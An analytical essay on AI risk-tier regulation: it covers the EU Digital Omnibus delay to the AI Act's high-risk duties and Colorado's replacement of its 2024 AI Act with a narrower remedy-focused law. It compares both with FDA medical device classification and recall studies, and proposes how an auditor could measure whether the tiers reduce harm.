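The EU AI Act's duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and exam scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

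The European Union's official reasons for postponing the original date mostly concern a lack of preparation. Standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council agreed in June, these delays had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

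The same text acknowledges that the old definition of "safety component" wasn't clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and risked putting too many in the high-risk tier. Lawmakers therefore narrowed the definition. This supports the complaints from Schnitzer and colleagues' participants, but also shows that lawmakers can fix an unclear tier without abolishing it.

Another delay is possible. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for makers of regulated products, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale. If the Commission takes until the September deadline, the maker of an exam scorer will have three months to read the monitoring guidance and change its plans. The Commission has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

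The Omnibus also reduces the information a provider must enter in the EU database when it claims that an Annex III system is exempt. This saves some paperwork, but the omitted information could have shown outsiders whether companies apply the exemption consistently. Authorities can still demand the full assessment.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado went further than the EU and replaced its risk-tier law before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act, one of the first broad state laws on AI, would have placed duties on companies that built or used "high-risk" systems. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement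 on 14 May.

The replacement for the Colorado AI Act passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" |
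| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| After a decision against someone | | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review |

The right-hand column follows the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes what legislators dropped, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed.

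Colorado's new law still sorts AI by use, covering decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, much as Annex III does. Because the state kept a use-based tier and made its duties lighter, the repeal of the earlier law is weak evidence that legislators found such tiers impossible to define.

The larger change is from preventing harm to remedying it. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 100 applicants. If one in twenty of them asks for a human review, and every review catches the mistake, five people get a second chance. A preventive duty that cut unfair rejections by only a tenth would help ten. The remedy would help 50 if half of those applicants asked for a review, but they need to be able to tell that something went wrong, so a lot depends on how much they can learn from the explanation they receive.

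Both sides still dispute those details. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes its final rules, and complained that the state had produced no numerical estimate of the costs (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Privacy and consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

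### Unworkable or untried

One reading of this history is that risk tiers don't work in practice. Experts can't always agree on a system's tier, large companies need help answering the questions, and the EU had to rewrite a central definition. Ebers had already called the categories largely arbitrary. On this view, lawmakers retreated because they found the rules would cost a great deal and cover the wrong systems.

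The other reading is that opponents weakened the tiers before anyone had tried them. In Colorado, technology companies warned that the 2024 law would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the law's replacement to growing worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own delay as signs. None of this is evidence from applying the law. If one government's delay encourages another's, tier laws can lose support in several places without any new evidence.

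The second reading fits the dates better, since neither set of duties ever applied, but it understates the design's faults. The EU's high-risk tier needs technical standards, guidelines and working authorities in 27 countries before companies can follow it with confidence. Governments failed to supply these on time, and a law that depends on so much preparation is more likely to be delayed than one aimed at five companies. This is a real weakness of broad tiers, but it does not mean they are impossible to apply.

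The classification studies suggest that use-based tiers seem workable for uses that lawmakers named clearly, such as ranking job applicants, but unreliable for products whose tier depends on another law or on how a customer sets them up. Guidance and precedent should reduce the number of products that are hard to classify. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the classes in EU medical device law cause less uncertainty than the AI Act's, probably because regulators have had decades of practice with them.

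The parts of the AI Act already in force can't settle the argument yet. The rules for general-purpose models have led to inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic but no published finding.

### What medical devices can show

Risk-tier rules for medical devices have a much longer record. Since 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted devices into three classes, from simple items such as bandages to implants that keep people alive. Most devices in the middle class go through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Devices in the highest class normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

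*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had judged could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had gone through the lighter review route, 21 (19%) had gone through premarket approval, and eight had been exempt from review. These figures appear to strongly support careful review, and they show that the FDA had put many devices that turned out to be dangerous in a tier with modest checks.

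It doesn't show that the lighter route makes a device more likely to fail, because far more devices take it. Dubin, Simon, Norrell and colleagues (2021) counted both the recalls and the devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval*. For devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, they found:

| Route | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
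|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter route | 28,246 | 3,012 | 10.7% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 | 27.1% |

About 97% of the recalled devices had taken the lighter review route, but devices with premarket approval were about two and a half times as likely to be recalled. Comparing the number of recalls without adjusting for how many devices took each route would make the lighter route look riskier.

The higher recall rate doesn't mean that strict review is useless or harmful, because the FDA reserves strict review for devices that are more dangerous to begin with. Suppose 40% of heart implants would be recalled without strict review and 27% are recalled with it. The review has prevented about a third of the recalls, but implants are still recalled more often than bandages. Doctors and regulators also watch implants more closely, so they find more of the faults. Recall rates don't measure injuries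 directly, since a recall can mean anything from removing a device to correcting its label, and an unsafe product that nobody recalls doesn't appear in the data.

The two studies therefore provide more evidence about how well the FDA sorts devices by risk than about how well its checks work. Devices in the top class do seem to be riskier, but a substantial minority of dangerous products end up in lower classes. AI regulators should expect similar misclassifications and will need a way to move a system to a higher tier quickly when reports of harm come in.

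Putting a product in a high-risk class also achieves little if the checks aren't strict enough for that class. For years the FDA let makers of metal-on-metal hip implants use a lighter review route, although the implants were in the highest risk class. DePuy recalled its version in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. The AI Act has a similar gap, because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will assess their own compliance.

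### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured whether an AI risk tier reduces harm. The studies of the AI Act cover the number of systems, confusion about the rules, and expected costs. They could not compare how many people AI systems injured or treated unfairly with and without the high-risk duties, because those duties haven't taken effect.

The delay leaves time to prepare such a comparison. An auditor could measure how often hiring tools now on sale reject qualified applicants, then repeat the measurement after December 2027. If the true rate fell from 2% to 1.5%, about 11,000 qualified applications in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The auditor would need to test many different tools, because results from a single product would be weak evidence about the others. The auditor would also have to compare them with similar software outside the high-risk tier,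 because AI may improve over the same period regardless of the rules.

The grace period for designs already on sale makes it harder to tell whether the rules reduce discrimination. A single lawful sale before the deadline is enough to qualify, so exempt tools and tools that must comply will be on the market together. Providers choose which side of the deadline to be on, and those with the weakest products have the most reason to sell one early. If the newer tools discriminate less, part of the difference will come from that choice, and an auditor will need records from before the deadline to separate it from the effect of the rules.
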